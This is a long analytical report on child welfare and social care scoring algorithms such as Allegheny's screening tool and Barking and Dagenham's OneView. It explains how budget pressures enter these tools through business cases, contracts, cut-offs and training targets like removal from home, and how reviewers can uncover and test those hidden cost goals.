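# When one social care algorithm must both protect people and save money: finding, measuring and contesting the hidden trade-off

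## How scoring tools came to serve both protection and budgets

Child welfare agencies and social care services use scoring tools to help decide whom to investigate, whom to help first and how much support to fund. Such a tool turns the records an agency holds about a person into a number or a category. Suppose a teacher in an American county calls the child abuse hotline about a pupil who comes to school hungry and unwashed. A call screener takes down the allegation and looks up the family. Software searches the county's records on the household and displays a score. The screener, often with a supervisor, then decides whether to screen the report in, which means sending an investigator, or screen it out, which means closing it without an investigation.

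American agencies make this choice millions of times a year. Child Welfare Monitor, a policy blog, reports federal figures showing that agencies screened in about 47.5 per cent of referrals, or 2.1 million, in the 2023 fiscal year and screened out the other 2.3 million or so. Several states said they were screening out more referrals because they had changed their rules or practice. Screening out a referral saves an agency the cost of staff time for a visit but may leave a child in danger.

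The best-known tool for this decision is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). The child welfare intake office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used it since August 2016. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the model uses records in the county's data warehouse to estimate how likely a child is to come to harm within two years. In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Erin Dalton, the county's director of human services, explained that these records include behavioural health and court files, and that the model produces a score from 1 to 20, with higher numbers for higher predicted risk. Screeners see the score when they assess what Pennsylvania calls general protective service referrals, according to the county's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*.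 They can open an investigation, offer services or choose something less intrusive. The county describes the score as a support for professional judgement, though it has also set scores at which the expected response changes.

### Two families of score

The AFST produces a risk score, a number that ranks people by the predicted chance of a stated event. Agencies use risk scores to choose whom to investigate or whom to see first. A needs score sums up, as a number or a class, how much support an assessor has found a person to need, and a funder can then attach hours of care or a sum of money to it. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), whose algorithm classifies older people for home care funding, produces a needs score. The link to spending is easier to see in a needs score, where each class can have a price, than in a risk score, where the spending comes from the staff time a visit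 takes and the cost of whatever the visit leads to.

To build a risk score, developers pick a training target, the recorded event that the model learns to predict. They cannot use harm itself, because much abuse and neglect is never recorded, so they use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. A common proxy is the child's later removal from home. Samant, Horowitz and colleagues, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), object that a removal does not show that anyone maltreated the child, just as an arrest does not show that the person committed a crime. Jason Baron, a Duke University economist who ran a trial of a risk model in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, told StateScoop that a high score there means a high predicted likelihood that the child will have been removed two years later. Officials easily mistake this for a prediction that the child will be harmed.

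An agency also needs a cut-off, the score at which the recommended or required action changes. Wherever the agency sets it, some people who need protection or support will not get it (missed cases), and the agency will impose some investigations or services where there is no need (unneeded interventions). With a given model, raising the cut-off reduces unneeded interventions but increases missed cases, and lowering it does the reverse. A better model can reduce both, but no model has eliminated either.

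From early on, agencies adopted these tools partly to save money. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020), in their *Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System*, describe an overburdened and underfunded service in which several states turned to algorithms both to cut costs and to find better ways of helping children. The data came from the states' automated case management systems, which a 1995 federal programme paid for. Of the 50 publications they reviewed, 28 dealt with models that predict future maltreatment and 15 with models that recommend where a child should live. Thirty relied on psychometric scales, which are standard questionnaires that score a child's or parent's strengths, needs and risks.

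Advocates of risk modelling have been open about its double purpose, at least in general terms. Chapin Hall's *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Outcomes in Child Welfare*, a brief from a research centre at the University of Chicago, recommends such modelling as empirical support for allocating resources when leaders face competing demands. Alex Adams, who runs the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF), told StateScoop that agencies must work out "how to protect vulnerable children while making the most of limited resources". The tools also look cheap to start. The think tank FREOPP (2026) tells agencies that they can usually build a model from the reports, investigations and placements already in their case files, without replacing their technology. Advocates stated the two purposes together but left open which should give way if they conflict.

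### Where protection and saving agree, and where they part

A scoring tool can often improve protection without raising spending. For example, a hypothetical county receives 1,000 reports a week, 100 of them about children in serious danger, and has the staff for 400 visits. If it chose visits at random, it would reach about 40 of those children. If a score placed 70 of them among the top 400 reports, the county would reach 70 for the same money. Most of the enthusiasm for risk scores rests on this kind of gain, which is real wherever the ranking is better than what workers did before.

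After the county visits the 400 families ranked highest, 30 endangered children remain among the other 600 families. Suppose the next hundred reports in the ranking include ten of those children. Visiting that hundred would find the ten, but it would add a quarter to the county's visits and send investigators to 90 families unnecessarily. Even an excellent ranking can't settle whether to make those visits. Someone has to judge whether finding ten children is worth the money and the 90 intrusions. If the county stops at 400 because it has staff for only 400 visits, it has set a capacity cut-off, which depends on its staffing level rather than on that judgement. The case just below the cut-off costs as much to visit as the one just above, and it may be just as serious.

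Framing the trade-off as safety against money leaves out the interests of those 90 families. An investigation is frightening in itself and can lead to a child's removal. Samant and colleagues describe Erin Yellow Robe, a member of the Crow Creek Sioux Tribe, who waited more than a year and a half to get her children back after authorities acted on an unsubstantiated rumour about prescription pills. According to a United Nations report cited by StateScoop, more than 75 per cent of US children taken into foster care enter it over allegations of neglect, many of which stem from conditions of poverty such as unstable housing or too little food. The children in such families stand to lose as much as their parents. Speaking in support of Idaho's risk model, Lance McCleve, the state health official responsible for it, called foster care traumatic for children and disruptive for families.

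Spending less does not always mean protecting less. An agency that stops investigating families who never needed it saves money and spares children the harm its investigations would have caused. But a council that closes a family support service may save money this year, miss the chance to prevent neglect, and have to investigate the same family later. Whose interests align also varies from case to case. A higher cut-off score for investigation can suit both families and the budget holder when endangered children need a lower one, while in other cases families and children both need practical help that the budget holder would rather not buy. A claim that a tool "reduces unnecessary investigations" therefore needs evidence of how many of the prevented investigations were unnecessary, because the number of visits avoided does not show whether families were spared needless intrusion or children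 were left at risk.

### Open limits and hidden ones

Every public service works within a budget, and limiting spending is not improper. The invented county's elected board could fund 400 visits a week, publish that figure, and state what happens to the reports ranked below it. Residents who think 400 is too few would then know what to ask for and whom to ask. Such an open budget limit would not ease the conflict between protecting people and saving money, but residents could see the conflict and argue about it.

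A limit on money or staff is hidden when it is presented to workers and families as a fact about the person. Say the county loses a quarter of its investigators and raises its cut-off so that only 300 reports a week clear it. Each week, a hundred families who would have been labelled "high risk" in the spring are now labelled "low risk", though nothing about their children has changed. The screener reads the label as a finding about danger, and the board never votes on the change. Needs scores can hide a limit in the same way. Officials can redraw the classes until the total cost fits the budget, and the assessor then tells an older person that her needs are moderate, when it would be accurate to say that the budget doesn't cover needs at her level.

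One rough test is to ask whether the label would change if the budget doubled. If it would, the label depends on the budget. A hidden conflict between objectives exists only in that case, because the people who lose out have no way to object to a choice that looks to them like a measurement. Objecting is even harder for people who don't know the tool exists. One person interviewed for an Associated Press (2022) investigation of these systems said that a lot of people do not know agencies use them.

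### How far the tools have spread by 2026

The US government now promotes risk models, and it makes its fullest case for them in ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an issue brief of 5 March. Most American agencies still rely on manual tools, in which a worker answers set questions with set weights. ACF calls these slow, prone to error and barely predictive, and it describes automated models as more accurate, more consistent and far less resource-intensive. It sees uses for the models well beyond the hotline, including supervising open investigations and assigning staff according to risk. The brief lists both better child safety and saved staff time as expected benefits, but its key points do not mention that an agency might have to choose between them.

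Funding followed in June, when ACF offered $6 million for pilots, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026). Open Minds' *ACF Offers 10 States $6 Million In Funding To Pilot Predictive Analytics* put the number of awards at up to ten. Agencies are to use the models to divert lower-risk families and flag high-risk cases, in the hope, Route Fifty explains, of improving the ratio of foster homes to children. That ratio improves when more foster parents come forward, but also when fewer children enter care, so a shortage of places gives agencies a reason unrelated to the families themselves to call more of them low-risk. Federal interest also extends to algorithms that do not score risk. Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026) describes a three-year, $600,000 federal pilot to match foster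 children with families.

Published counts of the agencies now using these tools differ widely. The ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) has the largest count. It found that agencies in at least 26 states and Washington, D.C. had considered such tools, and that jurisdictions in at least 11 states were using them. In December 2025, StateScoop found only a handful of agencies with the technology. It also reported that 21 state and local agencies had attended an ACF roundtable that month, and that only four of the states represented had counties with a model. A 2026 handout from the advocacy group Safe and Stable Futures lists six counties and one whole state, Idaho.

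Most of the gap comes from what each source counted. The ACLU included any model that uses public agencies' data to predict maltreatment for a child in a given situation or location, including tools that flag open cases as well as hotline scores. It also counted a whole state if one jurisdiction there had a tool. The roundtable figure covers only those who attended, and the handout showcases favourable examples. Together, StateScoop and the handout name users in six states: California, Colorado, Idaho, New York, Oregon and Pennsylvania. Oregon and New York City are missing from the handout, so even six may be too many for 2026. Few agencies therefore use the technology, but they serve a larger share of children because they include Los Angeles County, which has a large population.

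England is almost the reverse, with AI widely used in children's services but few visible risk scores. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026) surveyed the 151 responsible authorities in November and December 2025, and 110 replied. Of these, 79 per cent use AI in children's services. Of those that do, 95 per cent have Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant, and 53 per cent have Magic Notes, a product made for social care. Only 4 per cent of authorities have an AI strategy specific to children's services.

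The survey results do not rule out the use of risk scoring. The survey's list of AI tools had no entry for predictive models, but 18 per cent of AI users ticked "other", and 10 per cent of all respondents chose a maturity level whose description includes predictive analytics to support decisions. The Department for Education's *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026), a call for evidence from March, acknowledges that officials too have limited information on how councils use AI in practice.

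English councils do face budget pressure. *Rebalancing the system* (Horton and Franklin, 2026) puts spending on children's services at £14.7 billion in 2024/25, which is £2.5 billion a year more than in 2010/11 after inflation. Late intervention, mainly care placements and child protection work, made up 82 per cent of it, up from 62 per cent. Spending on early support fell by more than 40 per cent over the same period, from £4.4 billion to £2.5 billion. A child in care now costs a council over £100,000 a year on average, up from about £77,000 five years earlier. *Children's social care spending rises 21.6%* (Eichler, 2026) gives a smaller figure of £11.5 billion for 2025/26, but this covers only payments to outside suppliers, so it does not mean that total spending fell.

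Councils have not kept up with these costs. *England's councils face poorest finances since 2010* (Eichler, 2025) reports an Institute for Government finding that one in six upper-tier authorities, the councils responsible for social care, would need emergency funding in 2025/26. In its *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026), the institute warned that the emergency scheme was trapping some councils in a debt "doom spiral". A council that bought a risk score or a needs score today would be installing it in a service that overspent its budget by an average of 14.2 per cent a year between 2022/23 and 2024/25, according to Local Government Association figures in Local Government Lawyer's *LGA calls for sufficient funding for councils in Budget next week* (2025).

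## Finding the budget goal in the documents

Anyone checking a tool bought under that kind of pressure should start by listing every goal the tool serves, who set each one, and who gains if the agency meets it. Interviews alone will not produce this list. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Critical analytics?* (2024) studied OneView, a data system that the London borough of Barking and Dagenham bought in 2019. Staff told the researchers that they thought it was meant to improve relationships with residents, and most did not see it as a way to cut costs. Yet when the council decided to buy the system, saving money was the only benefit for which it had set a target. Staff may have answered honestly, since people who use a tool know what they want from it but may never have read the paper that justified the purchase.

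The documents to ask for are the business case, the tender and contract, the evaluation plan, the budget papers for the years around the purchase, and any rules the agency changed when it introduced the tool.

### The business case

A business case is the document in which officials argue that a purchase will be worth its cost. Budget goals tend to be most explicit there, because somebody in finance has to approve a figure.

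Hackney, another London borough, piloted the Early Help Profiling System, made by Xantura, the firm that also built OneView. The software drew on records of school exclusions, truancy, youth offending, domestic abuse and earlier contact with social care, and alerted social workers to families who might need help before a crisis. In Public Finance's *Calculating a positive future* (2015), Hackney's head of finance explained where the savings would come from. Early help would cost more at first, and the council would recover the money later by avoiding expensive events such as a child entering care. To claim a saving, it had to show that the event would very probably have happened without its help. The finance department would then put a price on each avoided event. In outline:

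*saving = (events avoided × cost of each) − cost of the extra early help and the software*

Nobody can count events that did not happen, so finance staff drew up low, middle and high scenarios and asked service managers and the finance director to agree to the assumptions.

According to Hackney Citizen's *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families*, Steve Liddicott, a senior manager in children's services, put the cost of keeping a child in care at "50-odd thousand pounds" a year. Hackney Council paid Xantura £361,400 in all, so it would have covered the bill by keeping only about seven children out of care for a year each.

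The head of finance also suggested that the software would pick out the families least receptive to services, and that the council might fast-track them through the system to avoid spending heavily on them early on. Unlike prevention, which saves money by helping a family sooner, this would save money by giving a family less early help because a model predicts that the help will fail. Officials can describe both as better targeting, so it helps to ask what staff would do differently to produce each promised saving.

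Much of the promised money would never have appeared in anyone's accounts. *Venture Spotlight*, published by London Councils, which represents the boroughs, advertised Hackney's system to other councils with savings of about £120,000 in teams working on the government's Troubled Families programme, about £150,000 in safeguarding teams, and over £700,000 in "cost avoidance". Barking and Dagenham's internal forecast for children's services, from December 2019, is similar, with £55,000 from staff time, £300,000 from moving cases to lower levels of support, and £777,000 of avoided cost. In both, about 70 per cent of the total is spending that would supposedly have happened otherwise. If care costs rise anyway, officials can still argue that they would have risen further, but that argument doesn't help a director who has already cut £777,000 from next year's placement budget.

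The £300,000 saving matters more than its size suggests because stepping a case down can mean ending a child protection plan and leaving the family with lighter support. This helps both the budget and a family that no longer needs close oversight. If the council does it too soon, the child becomes a missed case, but the forecast still shows a saving. Even the smallest figure was poorly supported. It depended on cutting the time staff spent gathering records and writing notes from 6 hours a case to 5.4. Three months later, another council document put the reduction in effort on similar work at 40 per cent. Neither document gave a source.

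Hackney abandoned its system in 2019 because it had not "realised the expected benefits", according to Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019). The council blamed limited data of uneven quality. It had also run the alerts alongside its usual work without acting on them, so the pilot could not have saved money by keeping children out of care. The pilot did flag seven children whom the council did not already know and who might have benefited from early help.

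Barking and Dagenham paused its alerts in children's social care in January 2020, and in housing and adult social care that April, because of capacity constraints. Its chief executive, Fiona Taylor, wrote in a foreword to the 2024 study that the council had since bought the platform again on a different basis and changed the business case. She credited OneView with saving hundreds of staff hours a month, mostly through easier access to records. The Ada Lovelace Institute did not set out to test whether the council achieved the forecast savings. So while the English claims are good evidence of what councils hoped to save, they provide almost no evidence that prediction produced those savings.

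### The contract, and what a refusal tells

A tender shows what an agency asked for, but the contract shows what it will pay for, which matters more if the supplier's fee depends on savings. EY and Xantura's *Building capacity through data and analytics to improve life outcomes*, a sales presentation from the consultancy and the software firm, contains unusually concrete targets. The firms offered to help a council keep 22 cases from escalating into care, "deflect" 125 from social care into early help, and move 20 to less intensive support five months early. They also aimed to halve the number of referrals that staff screen and then close without action.

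The firms' lessons from earlier projects included the risk that forecast savings fail to appear because services do not take up the tool. They proposed agreeing an auditable benefit target at the design stage, with incentives for both parties to reach it. The slides do not specify what form the incentives would take, and only a council's contract could show whether it agreed to any. Unlike a supplier on a fixed fee, one that earns more when social workers step cases down has a financial interest in how often its software prompts them to do so.

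Councils can also receive money from a third party. Hackney Citizen reported that central government paid councils £1,000 for each family referred under the Troubled Families programme, and that Xantura advertised that its tools could maximise these payments. A council with that incentive gains by finding more families, so a budget goal can lower a cut-off as well as raise it. Someone who searches the documents only for spending cuts will miss this kind of goal.

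Allegheny County's purchase looks different. The county's Department of Human Services explains in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) that it invited bids in 2014 for decision-support tools and predictive analytics, received 15 proposals and chose a team led from Auckland University of Technology. The first version of the AFST cost $1,185,424, about a third of which paid for two outside evaluations. The published breakdown lists a total for each supplier and shows no payment tied to savings, but only the contracts could rule out such a payment.

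Agencies often refuse such requests. Hackney withheld details of the datasets behind its system because its supplier, Xantura, had asked it to, citing commercial sensitivity. Xantura dropped the request two months later. The council had separately argued that telling families about the use of their records could prejudice the process. A commercial refusal shows that the supplier has a say over what the public learns, but it is not evidence of a secret savings target.

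A supplier can plausibly call the workings of its model a trade secret, but a council's forecast of its own savings is much harder to classify that way, so it makes sense to request the two separately. Similarly, in October 2023 Xantura withdrew its employees' consent to the research in Barking and Dagenham, and the researchers removed what those employees had told them about the model's risk factors. They kept the savings figures, which came from council documents.

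Sometimes an agency replies that it holds no such document, which can be worse news than a refusal. If there is no evaluation plan, for instance, nobody wrote down beforehand what would count as failure.

### The evaluation plan and the budget papers

Allegheny sought evaluators in December 2015, eight months before the AFST went live. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) lists protection and staffing goals together among the four things the evaluators were to assess. The tool was supposed to make screening more accurate, "maintain reasonable workload", reduce disparities between children of different ages and races, and make call screeners more consistent with one another.

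The definitions matter more than the headings. The evaluators counted a decision to screen a child in as accurate if the agency took further action after investigating, or if someone reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision to screen a child out as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time. The screen-in measure rises when investigators visit fewer families who needed nothing. Only the screen-out measure counts missed cases, and only if someone reports the child again. Workload meant the share of referred children whom the county screened in. The evaluators put no number on "reasonable", but they expected the share to stay about the same.

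Budget papers show whether a council is already counting on the savings from an algorithm. Worcestershire County Council is a current example, although its tool doesn't make predictions. Eichler reported on 17 November in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (2026) that the council is consulting on removing the equivalent of 22 full-time posts in children's and adult social care, with AI taking on administrative work. Social workers would use Beam Notes, which transcribes meetings and turns them into structured reports. This might free 20 to 30 per cent of their time. The council faces a £98 million budget gap next year and plans to cut the equivalent of 100 jobs in total. Unison, the public service union, called the social care roles "critical to safeguarding". Adam Kent, the deputy leader, replied that AI was a way to transform services, not to remove staff.

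If the tool frees 20 to 30 per cent of each social worker's time, it would take between 73 and 110 full-time social workers using it to free the equivalent of 22 full-time posts. If the council has fewer users than that, the freed time cannot replace the lost posts, and if it has about that many, no freed time is left for families. An hour counted as a saving in the budget goes to covering a deleted post, so it cannot also be spent visiting a child. The papers to request are those showing the assumed number of users, the measured time saved (as opposed to the potential figure) and the duties attached to the 22 posts.

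### Rules that change with the launch

Agencies often change their procedures when they install a tool, as Allegheny did with the AFST. Before the AFST, if a referral was not already heading for investigation, staff had to assess the family at home whenever the household included a child under 7. The county calls this visit a field screen. When the county fully introduced the tool on 1 December 2016, it lowered the age to under 4. It also began requiring visits where children were taught at home or online, where a family had had four or more referrals in two years without an investigation, or where staff needed more information to decide. Call screeners, who had mainly gathered facts for their supervisors, took a larger part in recommending what to do.

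Suppose a five-year-old with no younger siblings is reported to the hotline for the first time. In 2015, a worker had to see the home before the county could screen out the referral. In 2017, a supervisor with access to the score could screen it out without a visit. If the child is then reported again, the score may have misled the staff, or the old visit might have caught the problem. Comparing the years before and after can't separate these explanations, because the score was introduced at the same time as the visit requirement ended for such cases.

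Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince carefully attribute their findings to the tool "and associated policies", and suggest that the change in the visiting rule may explain why screening out became less accurate mainly at ages 4 to 6. The county's account is more convenient, because it credits the AFST with identifying more children who needed help but uses the visiting rule to explain the rise in repeat reports at those ages. The county could be right on both counts, but both results come from the same before-and-after comparison, which the rule change complicates. Comparing age groups helps a little, since the lower age limit affected only some children, but the new grounds for visits applied to older children too. Changing the visiting rule six months earlier or later would have made the tool's effect much easier to see.

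The bundle can also hide a saving. Every visit that the county stops requiring frees staff time, but the evaluators' workload figure counts only children screened in for investigation, so it leaves out home visits that end with the referral closed. The county could have dropped hundreds of these visits and still reported an unchanged workload. Any overall saving depends on how many visits the new grounds added, which a monthly count of field screens by age and reason would show. The timing does not prove that saving was the motive, though the memo authorising the change might.

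New versions of an algorithm need the same check. When the county replaced its model in November 2018, it also made screening out the default for low-scoring referrals in which every child was at least 12.

### Goals, constraints and by-products

A saving mentioned in these documents may be a goal, a constraint or a by-product. An agency pursues a goal for its own sake and counts more of it as success. A constraint is a limit the agency must not exceed, and the agency gets no credit for staying further within it. A by-product is an effect the agency would not have changed the tool to get. Lower staff costs can be any of the three, so the document's label is weak evidence of which one they are. A better test is to ask what officials would do if staff costs rose or fell.

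In Allegheny, "reasonable workload" is listed as an aim but works more like a soft constraint. The evaluators described accuracy as the main stated goal, and wrote that a rise in investigations would not necessarily mean failure. It might mean that the county needed more investigators. Barking and Dagenham's £1.2 million was a goal, with a sum and a date. Kent's description would make any staff saving in Worcestershire a by-product of better services, but a council that consults on deleting particular posts is counting on the saving. One way to test whether the saving is a goal would be to ask the council if it would still buy the software with every post kept.

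A constraint can become a goal if it is tightened over time. If the invented county from earlier must keep within 400 visits a week this year, 360 next year and 320 the year after, it has a savings programme, even if that term doesn't appear in its documents.

The table applies this to OneView, using the documents the Ada Lovelace Institute examined. The Insight Hub, the council's analytics team, was responsible for the project. "By 2024" means that the study published the figure that year, though the council may have disclosed some figures earlier. Staff emphasised better outcomes for residents in public presentations, but the council had set no measure of those outcomes when it bought the system.

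| Goal | Who gains | Source | Measure | Owner | Was the public told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower spending on children's, adults' and homelessness services | Council budget | Procurement report, December 2018 | £1.2m by year three | Council, as buyer | By 2024 |
| Moving children's cases to lower levels of support | Council budget; families ready for less oversight | Internal project report, December 2019 | £300,000 by the end of year three | Insight Hub | By 2024 |
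| Stopping cases from getting worse | Children, families and council budget | Internal project report, December 2019 | £777,000 of avoided cost by the end of year three | Insight Hub | By 2024 |
| Less time spent gathering records | Staff and council budget | Internal project report, December 2019 | 36 minutes a case; £55,000 by the end of year three | Insight Hub | By 2024 |
| Fewer serious incidents of harm | Children | Internal project report, December 2019 | Fewer serious case reviews (proposed) | Insight Hub | By 2024 |
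| Better outcomes and quality of life | Residents | Procurement report, December 2018 | None at purchase | Council, as buyer | Yes, in public presentations |
| Meeting targets in Supporting Families, the successor to Troubled Families | Council income; families who get help | Chief executive's foreword, 2024 | The programme's own targets | Central government and the council | Yes, in 2024 |
| Cleaner records (a by-product) | Staff and residents | Internal project report, December 2019 | Errors found while building the system | Insight Hub | By 2024 |

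## Checking what the score was trained to predict

Barking and Dagenham wrote down its savings forecast, but a budget can also affect a score through the training target, without being mentioned in any document. The usual proxies for harm are a child's removal, another call to the hotline, a service provided or an amount of money spent. All of these depend partly on what happened to the child and partly on what the agency could afford to do. The doubled-budget test therefore applies to the training data too. It checks whether the recorded number would have been different if the agency had had more money and the children had been in exactly the same danger.

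### Removal from home

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) explains why the AFST was trained to predict removal from home. Ideally, the model would have been trained on how many reported children came to harm within two years when no agency investigated or helped them, but such data never exist in child protection. Deaths and near-deaths are unambiguous, but in almost five years only 21 children in the county suffered one more than 50 days after a hotline call, far too few to train a model. (Staff had screened out ten of the 21.) Investigators' findings of maltreatment would have been more plentiful, but most of the county's referrals are general protective service referrals, for which such a finding has no very meaningful definition. Removal was more usable because workers take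 a child from home only when they are seriously concerned.

Removal would be a fair sign of danger in a service that always had a foster home to offer. Suppose instead that an agency's records identify 1,000 children in serious danger in a normal year, and that it removes 400 of them. The next year it loses part of its placement budget and removes only 250 of another 1,000 children in the same danger. A model retrained on the later year alone would predict a 25 per cent chance of removal for children with records like these, down from 40 per cent, which is a 37.5 per cent fall in predicted risk with no change in the danger.

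The effect depends on how the agency uses the prediction. If it investigates every child whose predicted risk is above 30 per cent, all 1,000 children would have qualified before the budget cut and none do now. (Real predictions are more spread out, so some would still qualify.) Fewer investigations will lead to fewer removals, which will lower the learned risk again at the next retraining. The effect can also be delayed. A model trained on both years together learns 32.5 per cent, which keeps these children just above the cut-off. They drop below it only when the agency next retrains without the normal year, and by then few people will connect the change with the budget.

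The AFST uses ranks instead. Allegheny County sets the scores so that each one covers 5 per cent of child-referrals, with 20 for the highest 5 per cent. Ranking therefore protects the scores against an even cut in removals. If removals fall by 37.5 per cent for everybody, the order stays the same and the same children score 20.

Cuts often affect some groups more than others. Suppose the agency runs out of foster homes for teenagers first. Of the 1,000 children, 500 are under five and 500 are teenagers, and in the normal year the agency removed 200 from each group. After the cut, it removes 190 young children and 60 teenagers. The retrained model predicts a risk of 38 per cent for young children and 12 per cent for teenagers. Young children in lesser danger, of whom the agency removes 15 per cent in either year, now rank above teenagers in serious danger. Ranks also hide a general rise in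 danger, because the top band always holds 5 per cent of children.

An agency that never retrains its model avoids this drift, but the model's predictions still reflect the budget of its training years. The second version of the AFST, which the county introduced at the end of 2018, was trained on referrals made between April 2010 and July 2014. Anyone checking a removal model should ask for yearly counts of investigations, removals and available foster places over the training period. If removals per investigation fell when places did, while hospital injuries and police reports held steady, the label probably reflects budget limits as well as risk. Budget cuts can also increase removals, since an agency that has closed its family support services may have little else to offer.

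### Repeat reports and services

The first version of the AFST used two models. One predicted whether a child whom the county investigated would be removed from home within two years. The other predicted whether someone would report a child again within two years if staff screened the call out. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child on the referral. In the county's own example, the older of two children scores 12 for removal and 15 for a repeat report, and the younger scores 7 and 11. The screen shows only 15, so the screener cannot tell whether the score is for removal or a repeat report.

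Another report and entry into care are not close substitutes. In the county's figures for 2010 to 2014, 53 per cent of children whom staff had screened out had another report within two years, and 5 per cent went into care. For children screened in, the figures were 45 and 13 per cent.

Allegheny County gave several reasons for dropping the repeat-report model in the second version. High scores could pick out families in custody disputes, or others who were reported repeatedly over the same matter. Screeners often did not think high-scoring calls needed investigation. Reporting is also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model that predicts it tends to overrepresent Black children. When the developers compared the scores with hospital injury records, the repeat-report model added nothing to the removal model.

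These are good reasons, but none concerns money, which affects whether people make repeat reports. A school that loses its counsellor will probably make fewer calls. The New Zealand researcher Emily Keddell described a more direct effect in Medical Xpress (2017). If a charity's contract rewards it for reducing repeat notifications, its staff have a reason not to report a child they are worried about. A model trained on the resulting records would rate families in the charity's programme as safer than they are.

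Service use is an even worse target, because families can only receive services that someone has funded. The Modernising Child, Youth and Family Expert Panel's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2016), a review set up by a New Zealand minister, estimated that around 76,000 children a year came into contact with the child protection agency but got little or no support, because no service existed for families below the legal threshold. A model trained to predict services received would have scored these children as needing almost nothing.

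A score can be trained to predict workers' own risk ratings, which can record a danger that the agency has no money to deal with, but these ratings can also be unreliable. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared the ratings on a widely used American assessment form with the notes in the same case files, for 2,000 cases from Washington State. In 31.5 per cent of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the worker had marked "no risk" for that item. A parent's poor cooperation with the agency was among the strongest predictors of a high overall rating, and workers judge cooperation largely by impression. The rating also affected the workload, because a case rated 2 or lower out of 5 got a lighter investigation in which nobody had to meet the child. An overstretched office therefore had a reason to rate a case 2, although the study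 did not test whether any office did so.

### Outcomes missing from the records

Past decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome, so a model learns only from the cases that earlier workers chose to investigate. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Allegheny's developers had 82,211 records, each covering one child on one referral, and built the second AFST from the 45,801 that staff had screened in. Some of the children in the other 36,410 records may have entered care after a later report, but nobody can know what an investigation would have found at the time. If screeners in those years rarely investigated a certain kind of family, the model has few examples of what investigators find there, yet the county still scores such families. Staff shortages make this worse, because an agency that investigates fewer reports records fewer outcomes. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic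 Fairness* (2020) describes the same gap later in a case, when an agency decides whether to send a child home and can learn whether going home was safe only for the children it sends.

Recorded outcomes include the effect of whatever the agency did. Suppose 100 families have similar records. Without a visit, each would have a 50 per cent chance of another crisis, and a visit cuts that to 10 per cent. The agency visits 80 of them and later records about 18 crises, 8 among the families it visited and 10 among the rest. A model trained on those records puts each family's risk at about 18 per cent. An agency that relies on it may stop visiting the families whom visits helped most.

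*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) analyses this problem with child welfare hotline data. An ordinary model estimates *E[Y | X]*, the average outcome *Y* for families with records *X* under past decisions (the 18 per cent). A screener needs *E[Y⁰ | X]*, where *Y⁰* is the outcome if nobody investigates (the 50 per cent). Researchers can estimate this from the families that staff screened out, provided that families with records *X* had some chance of being screened out and that the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Nobody can test the second condition, which fails if, for example, a screener acted on something in a caller's voice but didn't record it.

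Changing the AFST's target had a drawback that the county did not list among its reasons. The repeat-report model estimated what happens when the county leaves a family alone, which is the question a screener faces, though the event it predicted was noisy. The removal model predicts a more serious outcome, but it estimates how likely that outcome is once the county has investigated.

### The hospital check

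The removal model's accuracy measures how well it predicts the county's own decisions to remove children, so it can't show whether the model predicts harm. For a randomly chosen pair of children, one who later entered care and one who did not, the second version of the AFST has about a 76 per cent chance of scoring the first child higher.

The developers therefore linked the referrals to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most of the county's children use. The table gives Allegheny County's published results for hospital contacts after a referral. Each figure is an odds ratio comparing children in the high-risk group with all the others, and 1 means no difference.

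| Reason for hospital contact | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Suppose that 10 per cent of the lower-scoring children later went to hospital with an injury. The odds ratio of 1.73 in the first row would then mean that about 16 per cent of the high-scoring children did. With the separate ratios, the figure would be between 13 and 14 per cent for Black children and about 17 per cent for the others.

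The injury result is evidence that the score reflects something beyond the county's own habits, since the hospital has no part in choosing whom the hotline screens in, but it shows less than the county concluded. The developers included cancer as a placebo, because abuse does not cause it and a score specific to abuse should be unrelated to it. They saw no strong correlation and took this to suggest that the AFST was identifying children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only". For children who are not Black, however, the odds ratio for cancer (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43) was higher than the one for abusive injury. That interval is wide and the result may be due to chance. But in both groups the score is also more strongly related to injuries in general than to abusive ones, which would be expected if it partly measures poverty, poor health or how readily a family goes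 to this hospital. Doctors may also miss some abusive injuries, which would weaken the relationship in the second row.

The link between scores and injury was weaker for Black children, possibly because the county had been removing them at lower levels of danger. A model trained on those removals would give some Black children scores that were too high. Differences in how the two groups use hospitals could also explain the weaker link.

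*Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) criticises an earlier hospital study by the AFST's lead developer because agencies tend to intervene in high-risk families, which muddles any link between score and injury. The objection applies only partly here. The AFST did not exist when these families were reported, so its scores cannot have prompted any intervention. But staff investigated more than half of the referrals for other reasons, and some of those investigations may have prevented injuries, in which case the odds ratios are too low.

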